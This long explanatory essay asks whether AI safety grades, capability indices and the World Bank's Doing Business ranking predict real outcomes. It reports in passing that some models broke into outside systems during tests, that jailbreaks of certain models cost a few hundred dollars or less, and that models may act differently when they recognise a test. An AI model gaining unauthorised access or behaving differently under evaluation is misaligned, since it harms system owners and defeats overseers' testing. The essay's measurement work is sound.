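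None of these ratios distinguishes between developers, so a fall of 80 per cent for the industry is compatible with good grades predicting fewer incidents, more incidents or nothing. To find out which, researchers would need exposure figures for each company, and the right figure depends on the type of incident. The number of conversations is a sensible measure for harm to a chatbot's users, but for break-ins during tests the relevant measure is the number of test runs. Anthropic's July report is unusual in giving that number. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If the other eight companies published equivalent figures, comparing them would be fairly easy.

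### Do the grades agree with direct tests of safeguards?

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by attacking the safeguards and seeing what it takes to defeat them. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, did this with four models, running several hundred thousand prompts and treating all four in the same way. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published on 29 July 2026, estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's software would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak". Such a method gets past the safeguards on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons or hacking.

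| Model | Developer's score in the AI Safety Index | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.66 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.28 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.01 | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.65 | $58 for all areas, $24 for hacking alone |

The order of the four models agrees with the grades. Because the top two are tied, two of the 24 possible orders would have matched, so the agreement would arise by chance one time in 12. The Institute stopped collecting evidence eight weeks before FAR.AI published, so the reviewers cannot have seen these results.

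However, the gaps between the companies' scores do not match the gaps in what their safeguards cost to defeat. Google DeepMind's score is close to OpenAI's and far above xAI's, but Gemini's safeguards cost at most a few hundred dollars to defeat, much like Grok's. A government department that chose Google because its grade was close to OpenAI's would have got much weaker protection against this kind of misuse. The index covers whistleblowing, military work and plans for future systems as well as safeguards, so its overall score could be accurate and still mislead that department.

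FAR.AI warns that withstanding its attacks does not certify a model as secure. It tested only some of the possible attacks, and an expert could find more vulnerabilities than its automated attacker did. The comparison also leaves out the five other companies that the Institute graded. Four of those scored between 0.33 and 0.88, and a buyer has most reason to question whether the order of developers like these is meaningful.

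A weak safeguard can cause incidents but is not itself an incident. Still, FAR.AI's comparison gives the index its best support so far, because it gave each model the same exposure and did not rely on companies to report their own failures. Comparing it with the UK institute's test also helps explain why the evidence seems to conflict. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had their safeguards on in FAR.AI's comparison and withstood attempts to misuse them. In the UK test, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had some safety filters off and were the only models that clearly exceeded the limits.

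### What a fair test would require

Researchers who want to test the index properly should start by publishing a definition of an incident before they look at any. The definition could include every case in which a model gained unauthorised access to an outside system or a developer had to withdraw a feature because it had harmed users. People who don't know the grades should decide which events qualify, how serious they were and which company was responsible. Several break-ins with the same cause should count as one incident.

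They would then take the grades from one edition and count incidents that happened after its evidence closed, whatever the date of disclosure. The count has to stay open for a while, since Anthropic needed about seven months to find the incident from January 2026. A suitable equation is:

log(expected incidents) = a + b × grade + c × capability + d × past incidents + log(exposure)

Including the logarithm of exposure this way makes the equation compare incident rates instead of totals. If grades add predictive power, b will be clearly below zero. A value of −0.7, for example, would mean that one more grade point goes with about half as many incidents for the same exposure, capability and past record. The equation omits detection and disclosure because outsiders cannot measure them. The best way to deal with them is to concentrate on incidents that outsiders would notice anyway, or to have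 independent auditors search every company's records the same way.

The main obstacle is the small number of observations. Each company in each edition provides one, and the four editions so far cover 6, 7, 8 and 9 companies, or 30 observations in total. A test would need about 85 independent observations to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.3 between grades and later incident rates. That correlation is a little weaker than the −0.39 that Ledesma and colleagues found for pandemic preparedness after correcting the death figures. With nine companies and two editions a year, the Institute would reach 85 observations in about three years.

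But gradings of the same company are not independent. Anthropic's three nearly identical scores provide little more information than one. If a company's incident rates in different periods have a correlation of 0.5, and its grades hardly change, the equivalent number of independent observations is roughly:

companies × editions / (1 + 0.5 × (editions − 1))

For nine companies and ten editions, which would take five years, this gives the equivalent of about 16 independent observations. The number would never exceed 18, however long the Institute kept grading the same nine companies. To reach 85, it would have to grade about 54 companies four times each, or some 215 company-editions. Adding developers would therefore help far more than waiting. It would also bring in smaller firms with moderate exposure and a wide range of practices, which the index now leaves out. This matters because today's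 high scorers are also the largest and most capable developers. If grades and exposure had a correlation of 0.8, separating their effects would nearly triple the number of observations needed.

Counting incidents instead of companies leads to a similar conclusion. If the better-graded half of the industry had half as many incidents as the other half for the same exposure, researchers would need about 70 independent incidents to detect the difference reliably. The break-ins of 2026 had perhaps two independent causes, so they would count as only about two incidents.

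It would be quicker for an institute to run every graded company's models through the same long, realistic tasks after each edition, thousands of times each, and count harmful actions. This would remove most of the luck that comes with rare events, so any real relationship between grades and harmful actions would appear as a stronger correlation. If the correlation were as strong as −0.7, about 14 companies would be enough to detect it. However, models may behave differently when they recognise a test. For this reason, Anthropic doubts that its own simulations show how its newer models would act on the real internet.

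## Do AI capability indices predict performance outside the test?

Safety scorecards mostly grade what companies disclose. Capability indices instead measure how often each model succeeds at the same set of tasks, so they depend far less on detection and disclosure. A released model also stays the same until its developer replaces it. Both facts make performance easier to predict, but buyers and governments want to know how models will do on work that no test includes.

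### Two ways to compute a capability score

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average, like most national indices. Version 5.0.1 combines nine tests in four categories, with each category worth 25 per cent.

| Category | What the tests cover, with weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | Long business projects (15%), office workflows across several apps (5%), questions about long documents (5%) |
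| Coding | Changes to open-source software (15%), tasks in a command-line terminal (10%) |
| Science | Scientific tasks in a terminal (15%), hard problems with numerical or symbolic answers (10%) |
| General | Factual recall (10%), not making up answers (5%), difficult questions from many fields (10%) |

Most of these tests produce a percentage. For the business projects, judges compare pairs of submissions, and Artificial Analysis turns the results into an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players by whom they beat. It then converts the rating with fixed end points, much as the World Economic Forum did in its later editions:

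score = (Elo rating − 500) / 2000

Ratings outside the range count as 0 or 1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a rating of 1,800 for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and 1,569 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index converts these to 0.65 and 0.53 and gives them a weight of 15 per cent, which puts Opus 5.5 ahead by 1.7 points on the index's 100-point scale.

Opinion affects the index through the grading as well as the weights. AI models grade tests that carry at least 35 per cent of the weight, for example by judging which of two reports has the deeper analysis.

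Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, wanted to compare models released years apart. Old models get almost nothing right on new tests, and new models get almost everything right on old ones, so no single test separates them all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and tests on one scale by assuming that a score depends on how far a model's capability exceeds a test's difficulty:

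score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4o, with an estimated capability of 1.77, should score 33 per cent, and GPT-5, at 2.65, should score 88 per cent.

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the models' actual scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI now publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses 41 tests.

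Nobody sets the weights in this method, but the choice of tests still affects the rankings. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one test into two similar halves would make it count twice. Google DeepMind, whose models are among those ranked, paid for the work.

### Why scores on different tests rise together

Both methods assume that a model that is good at one kind of task is usually good at others. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how far this is true by comparing the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the scores on a common scale and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. That combination accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in scores, and the average correlation between two tests was 0.68.

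The main reason is probably the scale of training. Among models that had not yet had their final training as chatbots, rankings by combined score and by computing power used in training had a correlation of 0.97. More training improves nearly every ability at once, much as higher income pays for better roads, schools and hospitals.

The sample also makes the agreement look stronger than it would be among leading models. Its smallest model had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and its largest had more than a hundred times as many. Almost any two tests will agree about which model is better when the models differ that much. The leading models are much closer together. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had tied on its index, but Astra scored 33.2 per cent on the index's questions about long documents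 and Fable 5.1 scored 26.2 per cent.

Ho and colleagues found similar specialities. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on a programming test than the team's single number predicted, and several scored lower than predicted on a test that used images. They cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who extracted a second component from much the same data and named it "Claudiness". Models that rank high on it are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

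A single number therefore reflects a model's general level but not its particular strengths. Artificial Analysis partly makes up for this with separate indices for fields such as law and finance, weighting each ability by how often the work requires it.

An average score also doesn't show whether users can predict when the model will fail. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) give the example of one system that answers 66 per cent of questions correctly and another that answers 50 per cent correctly but fails predictably. A user who can tolerate few errors may be better off with the second, because they can give it only the questions it can handle. *PredictaBoard* also cites research in which people were barely better than chance at guessing which questions GPT-4 would answer correctly.

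### From one set of tests to another

Ho and colleagues checked their capability scale against a measure that was not part of it, the time horizons estimated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60 per cent of the models, and kept the rest to check it.

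Capability accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in time horizons. Among the 18 individual tests with enough data for the same comparison, the median test accounted for 62 per cent. A test of advanced mathematics reached 97 per cent, but only about ten models had results on both measures, and a close fit is easier to get with so few. Combining many tests gave a better forecast than most single tests.

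The result is much stronger than any found for the competitiveness indices and growth. However, METR's tasks are themselves automatically graded tests, mostly of programming and related skills, and the scale also includes programming tests.

### Index scores and freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is a much harder check because its tasks are real jobs that clients paid freelancers to do. Despite its name, it is a single test, not a composite index. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test has 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. Scale AI reports that the median project took about 11.5 hours and was worth $200.

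One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and realistic images of it in two kinds of gold. Another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what the professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave results for three newer models, and Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 has four more. In the table below, the Fable and Opus models are Anthropic's and the GPT models are OpenAI's. The index scores for the three models in the Center's paper date from June and July. Each rate corresponds to a whole number of successes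 out of 240 projects.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mid-2026* | | | |
| Fable 5 | 60 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Opus 4.8 | 56 | 8.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | Within a point of Opus 4.8 | 6.3% | 15 |
| *Late 2026* | | | |
| Fable 5.2 | 65 | 41.3% | 99 |
| Opus 5.5 | Joint leader before Fable 5.2 | 21.3% | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Fable 5.1 | Tied with GPT-6 Astra in September | 17.9% | 43 |

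The mid-2026 index scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026), except GPT-5.5's, which comes from an earlier report by the same company (2026). Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model at 57 points, and the company's November page on Fable 5.2 lists that model at 65. Its *LLM Leaderboard* ranks Fable 5.2 first. A version of the leaderboard that seems to predate Fable 5.2's release had Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in the lead, so Opus 5.5 presumably ranks above GPT-6 Astra.

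The order matches in both groups. Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 led on the index and completed the most projects. The models that were level or nearly level on the index also had similar automation rates. Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by one project. Astra beat Fable 5.1 by seven projects, or 2.9 percentage points, but with 240 projects, a difference of less than about 7 points at these automation rates could easily be chance.

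Fable 5.2 scored 14 per cent more than GPT-6 Astra on the index but completed twice as many projects. In July, the leader scored four points more on the index and completed almost twice as many projects. Anyone who assumed that useful work was proportional to index score would have badly underestimated both leaders.

This can happen even if the index measures ability well, because a client accepts or rejects a whole project. Suppose a project has 20 parts, and all must be right. A model that gets each part right 90 per cent of the time will complete 12 per cent of such projects (0.9^20). At 93 per cent, it will complete 23 per cent, nearly twice as many.

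It is still hard to predict from index points what share of projects a model will automate. In July, four more index points added 7.5 percentage points to the automation rate, or about doubled the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures). Fable 5.2 was eight index points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Adding 7.5 percentage points twice gives a forecast of 36 per cent for Fable 5.2, while doubling the odds twice gives 53 per cent. The actual rate was 41 per cent. Both methods are reasonable, but their forecasts differ by 17 percentage points. Artificial Analysis also changed the tests in its index between July and November, so a point may not mean the same in both periods.

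Looking at individual tests doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's table has nine other tests with scores for all four of the late-2026 models. On a test of operating ordinary computer programs, which many freelance projects require, Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 by only 89.3 to 87.2 per cent. On the long business projects, Opus 5.5's Elo rating was slightly higher. The gap on a simulated robotics test (64.9 to 39.4 per cent) was closer to the one in freelance work, but nobody would have known beforehand to choose that test.

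The comparison is also limited because the index scores in the table are for models at their highest effort setting, but Fable 5.2 did the freelance projects at a lower one. In July, the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project and the other two models up to $50. Fable 5 costs more to run, but less than twice as much per task as Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis's tests, so the larger budget may have given it somewhat more opportunity to improve its work, although few projects were meant to reach the limit.

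Seven models are also too few to show that the index adds predictive power beyond simpler facts such as release dates. Fable 5.2 was the newest of the late-2026 group, so a reader who just picked the newest model would have chosen the same winner.

#### A judge that ranked well and measured badly

The Center for AI Safety found the same pattern when it tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge inspected each project's files and decided whether a client would accept the work. The researchers set its threshold so that the success rate it gave four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3 per cent, then applied the judge to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

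The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But it accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as the human evaluators did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. Catching this required opening the 3D model in the right program, a kind of work that AI models still do poorly.

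The Intelligence Index also relies partly on AI judges. Its tests and methods are different, so its scores may not be inflated by the same amount. But if answers from newer models mislead AI judges more often, the index could overstate progress while still ranking the models correctly.

The Center for AI Safety also found that AI models succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on freelance projects that had taken people longer. A model could produce some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but it could not reliably transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. The time horizon, which Epoch AI's scale predicted well, is therefore a poor guide to which freelance projects a model can do.

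### From finished tasks to useful results

People may also judge answers by different criteria from those used in a test. On Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.62 between models' ratings and their capability scores. That correlation is clearly positive but leaves room for large exceptions. When GPT-5.5 ranked first on the Intelligence Index in 2026, it was outside the top five in most of Arena's categories.

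Employers care more about finished work than about votes. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

One possible reason is that writing code is only part of producing software. Somebody must also decide what to build, review the code and fix what doesn't work. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, output rises to:

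1 / (share of other work + share of coding / 2.8)

If coding is 36 per cent of the work, the calculation gives 30 per cent more releases. The real share may be different, because programmers might also have used AI to write more code for each release, or code that nobody needed. The 180 per cent figure is also the largest effect on activity, so comparing it with the 30 per cent exaggerates the typical loss.

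These figures compare work with and without AI, not models with different scores, so they do not test any index directly. But they show why even an accurate forecast of coding ability could be a poor forecast of software output. In this example, infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56 per cent until people also sped up the other work.

### Do safety benchmarks measure anything apart from capability?

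Ren and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether tests that developers present as evidence of safety really measure general ability. If so, a company could train a larger model, report better safety scores and take credit for safety work it never did. The researchers call this "safetywashing".

For each safety test, they arranged the scores so that a higher number meant a safer model, then calculated the rank correlation with the capability score described above. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

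| What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognises ordinary moral norms | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Resists jailbreak prompts written by people | −0.31 |
| Doesn't just tell users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests were closely correlated with capability. Some tests with similar names gave opposite results. More capable models knew more about ethics, but a test of harmful behaviour in text-based games had a correlation of −0.50 with capability, so models that know more about ethics don't seem to behave more ethically.

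The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a lower score is better. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time and always 90 per cent confident scores 0.09, while one that is right half the time and always 50 per cent confident scores 0.25. The more accurate model gets a better score even though both are perfectly calibrated.

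On the same set of questions, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated with it at 0.20. A developer that reports Brier scores for a new model may therefore be reporting little more than the model's accuracy.

A safety test that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. A model that no longer repeats medical myths is safer for patients, even if it improved only because it was larger. Ren and colleagues argue that such problems will probably shrink anyway as models improve, so safety researchers should work on the ones that won't. For someone rating developers, the correlation is a reason to compare safety scores at equal capability, just as researchers compare countries at equal income. This is still necessary when many safety tests are combined, because capability raises some scores and lowers others, and its effect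 on the total depends on which tests are included.

These correlations date from 2024 and cover models much weaker than today's, and at least one may have reversed. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were somewhat easier to jailbreak. In FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were by far the hardest to jailbreak, and they scored 60 and 59 on the Intelligence Index at about the same time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much easier to jailbreak and scored 46. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and FAR.AI used different attacks from Ren and colleagues. But the link between capability and resistance to jailbreaking depends on how much the leading developers spend on safeguards, so it can change from year to year.

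Capability indices also partly measure safety. In the Intelligence Index's test of office workflows, a model scores zero on a task if it breaks a rule, and the index gives 5 per cent of its weight to not making up answers. A correlation between this index and a safety score would partly reflect that overlap. The break-ins of 2026 show that stronger models can still be more dangerous in some settings.

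### Why this is easier than forecasting growth

A country's growth over several years depends on the decisions of millions of people, and on wars and crises that nobody could predict from a competitiveness score. With a capability index, the test and the outcome usually both involve the same model doing a task, often within months of each other. An index of programming tests should predict fairly well how models perform on a company's own code, and the freelance projects suggest that the ranking can hold for rather different work. Economic growth from AI would be much harder to predict from the same scores, since it also depends on how firms reorganise, what customers buy and how quickly everyone else adapts.

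Predicting the capability of future AI models is more like forecasting economic growth, although capability has grown more steadily than most national economies. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units of capability per year, which corresponds to time horizons growing 7.6-fold. When they extended the trend up to September 2024, it slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because developers had begun to train models to reason at length before answering. A later analysis of the whole series dated the acceleration to April 2024, when the yearly gain nearly doubled from 0.35 to 0.69 units.

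A company choosing between existing models can test them on its own work instead of relying on an index. The main obstacle is cost. To distinguish reliably between a model that completes 41 per cent of projects and one that completes 21 per cent, the company would need to give each model about 80 projects and have people check the results. An index is a cheap way to choose which two or three models to test.

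## What happened when money and prestige depended on national rankings

Far more has depended on national rankings than on the indexes companies use to shortlist AI models, where a company loses little if the index is wrong. Presidents have promised voters a specific rank, and a US aid agency uses scores to decide which countries may receive hundreds of millions of dollars. The World Bank's Doing Business ranking is the best-documented case, because political scientists studied how governments responded to it and investigators later read the emails of the people who produced it.

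### How governments responded to Doing Business

The Bank first put its data on business regulation online in 2002. It added lists of the best and worst performers in 2005, and from 2006 it ranked every country it covered. It wanted countries to compete. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) quotes Bank staff who wrote in 2005 that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

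Many governments wanted to raise their rank. Doshi and colleagues searched English-language news from 2016 and found senior officials from 26 countries discussing the ranking. Officials in half of those countries had publicly committed to a target rank. Vladimir Putin, for example, wanted Russia to climb from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018. By 2015, more than 50 governments had committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms.

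Countries with such committees made an average of 2.7 reforms a year between 2007 and 2014, compared with 1.2 in other countries. Those with committees rose 11 places over the period, while the others fell 13. Governments that already wanted to reform were more likely to set up a committee, so this doesn't prove that the committees caused the reforms. Doshi and colleagues also knew which committees existed by 2015 but not when each began.

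A reform raised a country's rank by about 1.03 places if the country had a committee and by 0.55 places if it did not. The committees may have chosen larger reforms, but they may also have chosen the reforms that earned the most points.

To test whether publishing the ranking made a difference, Doshi and colleagues looked for a break in 2006 in four measures of how hard it was to start a company: the cost, the number of procedures, the number of days and the minimum capital. For cost, the equation had this form:

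log cost this year = a × log cost last year + r × ranked + t × year + controls + country constant + error

"Ranked" is 0 before 2006 and 1 from then on. The yearly trend matters because countries were already making it easier to start a company before the ranking existed. r was negative for all four measures without the trend, but when the trend was included, only cost (−0.052) and procedures (−0.019) showed a detectable break, and both were significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level.

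An r of −0.052 means costs were about 5 per cent lower in the first year. Lower costs partly carry over from one year to the next (a was 0.69), so the effect would eventually reach −0.052 / (1 − 0.69) = −0.17, or about 15 per cent. The same calculation gives about 9 per cent for procedures.

Doshi and colleagues call these effects modest. The Bank introduced its ratings gradually, which would blur any break in 2006 and make the effect look smaller than it was. But every country got its rank in the same year, so there is no comparison group, and anything else that encouraged reform around 2006 would look like an effect of the rankings. One possibility is the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency that began work in 2004 and used Doing Business indicators.

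#### What investors made of a rank

Governments often said that a better rank would bring investment. Doshi and colleagues tested part of this belief with 150 American investment professionals. Everyone read the same figures for an unnamed emerging economy's growth, inflation, unemployment and income per head. One group also read that the economy ranked 30th in Doing Business, another read that it ranked 130th, and a third got no rank. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to recommend investing there.

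Investors who saw a rank of 30 rated their willingness to invest 1.1 points higher than those who saw a rank of 130, but only 0.15 points higher than those who saw no rank, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A bad rank therefore seems to have discouraged investors more than a good rank encouraged them. Even the effect of a bad rank is less certain than Doshi and colleagues suggest. They describe the gap between no rank and 130th as significant in all their tests, but after they adjusted for the investors' experience and type of work, it shrank from 0.98 to 0.59 points and no longer met the usual standard for statistical significance.

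The experiment measured what people said after reading a few lines about a country. Real investors have much more information, and Doshi and colleagues do not claim that a better rank brings in more money.

#### India's climb

Narendra Modi made the ranking a central part of his economic programme after he became India's prime minister in 2014. He promised to take the country from 130th to 50th, and later set a target of 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, the industry department published 46 proposals that closely followed the Bank's indicators. The government cut the time to register a company from 27 days to one, put licence applications online and exempted several kinds of business from licensing.

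Modi's government also copied the Bank's method at home. It agreed on a 98-point plan with India's states and ranked them by how much of it they had carried out. Modi's party governed seven of the top ten states in one edition, and his finance minister used the low rank of Bihar, an opposition state, against its leader before an election. At the same time, Indian officials lobbied the Doing Business team for a better score.

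In the 2018 edition, India rose 30 places to 100th. Modi gave a speech about it, and the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi replied that the government should ask Indians whether doing business had become easier for them.

Doshi and colleagues conclude that Modi undertook these reforms more for their effect on the ranking than for their economic benefits. Their evidence is mostly statements by him and his officials, and a politician would boast about a good rank whatever the reason for the reforms. They accept that Modi would have pursued reforms without the ranking. The ranking most clearly influenced which reforms he chose.

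### Did firms notice?

Gandhi's question applies to every country that climbed the rankings, including Georgia, which aimed to move from 100th to the top 20 in two years and reached 18th. Doing Business measured what the law required, so a government could improve its score by changing the law, whether or not its officials changed what they did.

Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2011) compared these legal requirements with the World Bank's own surveys of real firms. According to Doshi and colleagues' summary, the two were largely unrelated. Some firms in countries ranked low for construction permits got them faster than firms in countries ranked higher, and many other parts of the index showed the same pattern.

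Suppose the law in country A requires steps that take 200 days, but officials let most firms skip them, and the typical builder waits 30 days. In country B, the law requires 60 days and officials follow it. B ranks higher, although its builders wait twice as long. If A's parliament cuts the legal requirement to 50 days, A overtakes B, but a typical builder in A may still wait 30 days.

The reform in A could still be worthwhile. Officials who can waive a 200-day procedure can ask for a bribe to do so, and firms have less reason to pay one when the procedure is shorter. A survey of existing firms also misses people who never opened one because the rules put them off. And a comparison between countries cannot show what happened within each country after a reform, since waiting times might have fallen everywhere from very different starting points. The study is strong evidence that a high rank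 was a poor guide to what firms experienced, but weaker evidence that the reforms were useless.

Other economists found that countries with better ranks attracted more foreign investment, and that countries where it was easier to start a company had more new companies. Doshi and colleagues point out that such correlations cannot separate the effect of better rules from the effect of a better rank. If investors trust the ranking, a country that rises in it could attract more money even if nothing has changed for firms already there.

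The Bank also counted almost any cut in the time or cost of complying with a rule as an improvement, whatever the rule was for. Trade unions and the International Labour Organization objected that countries could gain points by weakening protection for workers, and the Bank eventually removed the labour components. Environmental critics made a similar complaint about building permits, since a government can shorten the process by dropping the check for flood risk.

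### How the Doing Business ranking ended

In January 2018, Paul Romer, the World Bank's chief economist, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the Bank had manipulated the ranking to damage Chile's socialist government. He soon retracted the charge and left the Bank before the end of the month. In *Chart of the Week #3*, Sandefur and Wadhwa wrote that Romer's theory was probably not credible, "but neither are the Doing Business numbers".

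The Bank had often changed its method, and Chile's rank had tended to fall under the socialist Michelle Bachelet and rise under her conservative rival. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the Bank had made those changes for political or technical reasons.

Romer named the wrong country in his accusation. Less than three months earlier, the Bank had published a ranking in which its staff had improperly changed China's data.

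#### China's seven places

The Bank's own review confirmed in December 2020 that staff had altered data in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who was responsible. For *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

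In 2017, the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and China's contribution mattered. Chinese officials had complained repeatedly that their rank, 78th, did not reflect their reforms. The draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th. Its score had improved, but the countries around it had improved more.

Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Her staff then considered using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of an average of the two cities, but this would also have helped other large countries. Finally, a small group looked for data points they could defend changing without affecting any other country. They changed three data points, on starting a company, access to credit and paying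 taxes.

| China's data for the 2018 edition | Rank |
|---|---|
| As the team had calculated them | 85th |
| With Hong Kong included (rejected) | 70th |
| With three data points changed (published) | 78th |

The changes added nearly one point to China's score, on a scale of 100, and returned the country to the place it had held the year before. The team could do this through judgement calls, without inventing figures. On credit, for instance, experts disagreed about the effect of a Chinese law, and the team switched to the more favourable interpretation. Countries in the middle of the ranking had such similar scores that a few of these judgements could move China seven places.

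Machen and colleagues concluded that Georgieva and her adviser Simeon Djankov, a founder of Doing Business, had pressured the team. They found no evidence that Kim had directly ordered improper changes and did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. Djankov denied any role in revising the report. Georgieva, who by then headed the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her part, according to niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*.

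#### Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan

In the draft of the 2020 edition, Jordan led the list of countries that had improved most, with Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then a director in the Bank's research department, told the team that the report would lose credibility if Jordan led the list, because the country had economic and social troubles. An employee he sent to Jordan to check the reforms reported that the data were correct. The team instead raised Saudi Arabia's score by adding a point for its treatment of debts and lowering the recorded time its firms needed to comply with a new sales tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so the team changed its figure too, which did not affect its rank.

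Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on how to improve its Doing Business results. Djankov had also predicted in a speech there that those results would improve. He told the investigators that the idea of displacing Jordan came from two officials in the Bank's Middle East department, but both denied it.

In Azerbaijan's case, the changes lowered the score. Djankov suspected its government of influencing the local professionals who supplied the data. The team checked and confirmed most of the reforms, but he had three of them left out anyway. He also brought forward a change in method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The omissions reduced the country's score by nearly two points and took it off the list of top improvers.

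Djankov maintained that he was right about Azerbaijan, and his suspicion had some basis, since governments can pressure the local lawyers and accountants a ranking relies on. But the Bank had no written procedure for handling such suspicions, so one manager's opinion could override the team's evidence. Staff told the investigators that they feared retaliation if they objected. Some depended on short-term contracts for their right to stay in the United States.

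The World Bank discontinued the report in September 2021, according to The Anchor's *World Bank discontinues ease of doing business reports after ethics review*. The known changes affect four of about 190 economies, so they would barely alter a study that compared all countries, but they matter much more to anyone who relied on China's rank or the list of top improvers. They could also have spread to other rankings. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* lists the Global Competitiveness Index and two indices of economic freedom among those that used the Bank's data.

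### What the Bank changed in B-READY

The World Bank replaced Doing Business with Business Ready, which first appeared in 2024 and covered 50 economies. The latest edition, *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025*, came out in December 2025 and covers 101. The Bank planned a fuller edition for 2026 and hopes to cover about 180 economies by 2027.

The new index addresses the gap between law and practice by combining experts' answers with surveys of firms. It has separate scores, called pillars, for the rules, the public services that help firms follow them, and how efficiently the two work together. In the invented example above, country A would still score badly on its rules, but the efficiency score would reflect the 30 days its builders wait. The Bank also takes account of workers, consumers and the environment, so a country can no longer be certain of gaining points by cutting a safety check.

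To make tampering harder, the Bank has published a manual of procedures and safeguards for producing the data and reports. The WilmerHale lawyers had recommended written procedures, along with outside audits, a ban on sharing ranks before the report was final, and public access to the underlying data.

B-READY also scores countries on each pillar and topic without ranking them overall, so no official can demand to move from 85th to 78th. But the Bank may lose much of its influence as a result. When China led an effort to remove the ranks from Doing Business, the economist Steve Hanke objected that this would destroy the report's "usefulness as a policy tool". Journalists can average the pillar scores and publish their own ranking, but a prime minister is less likely to campaign on it.

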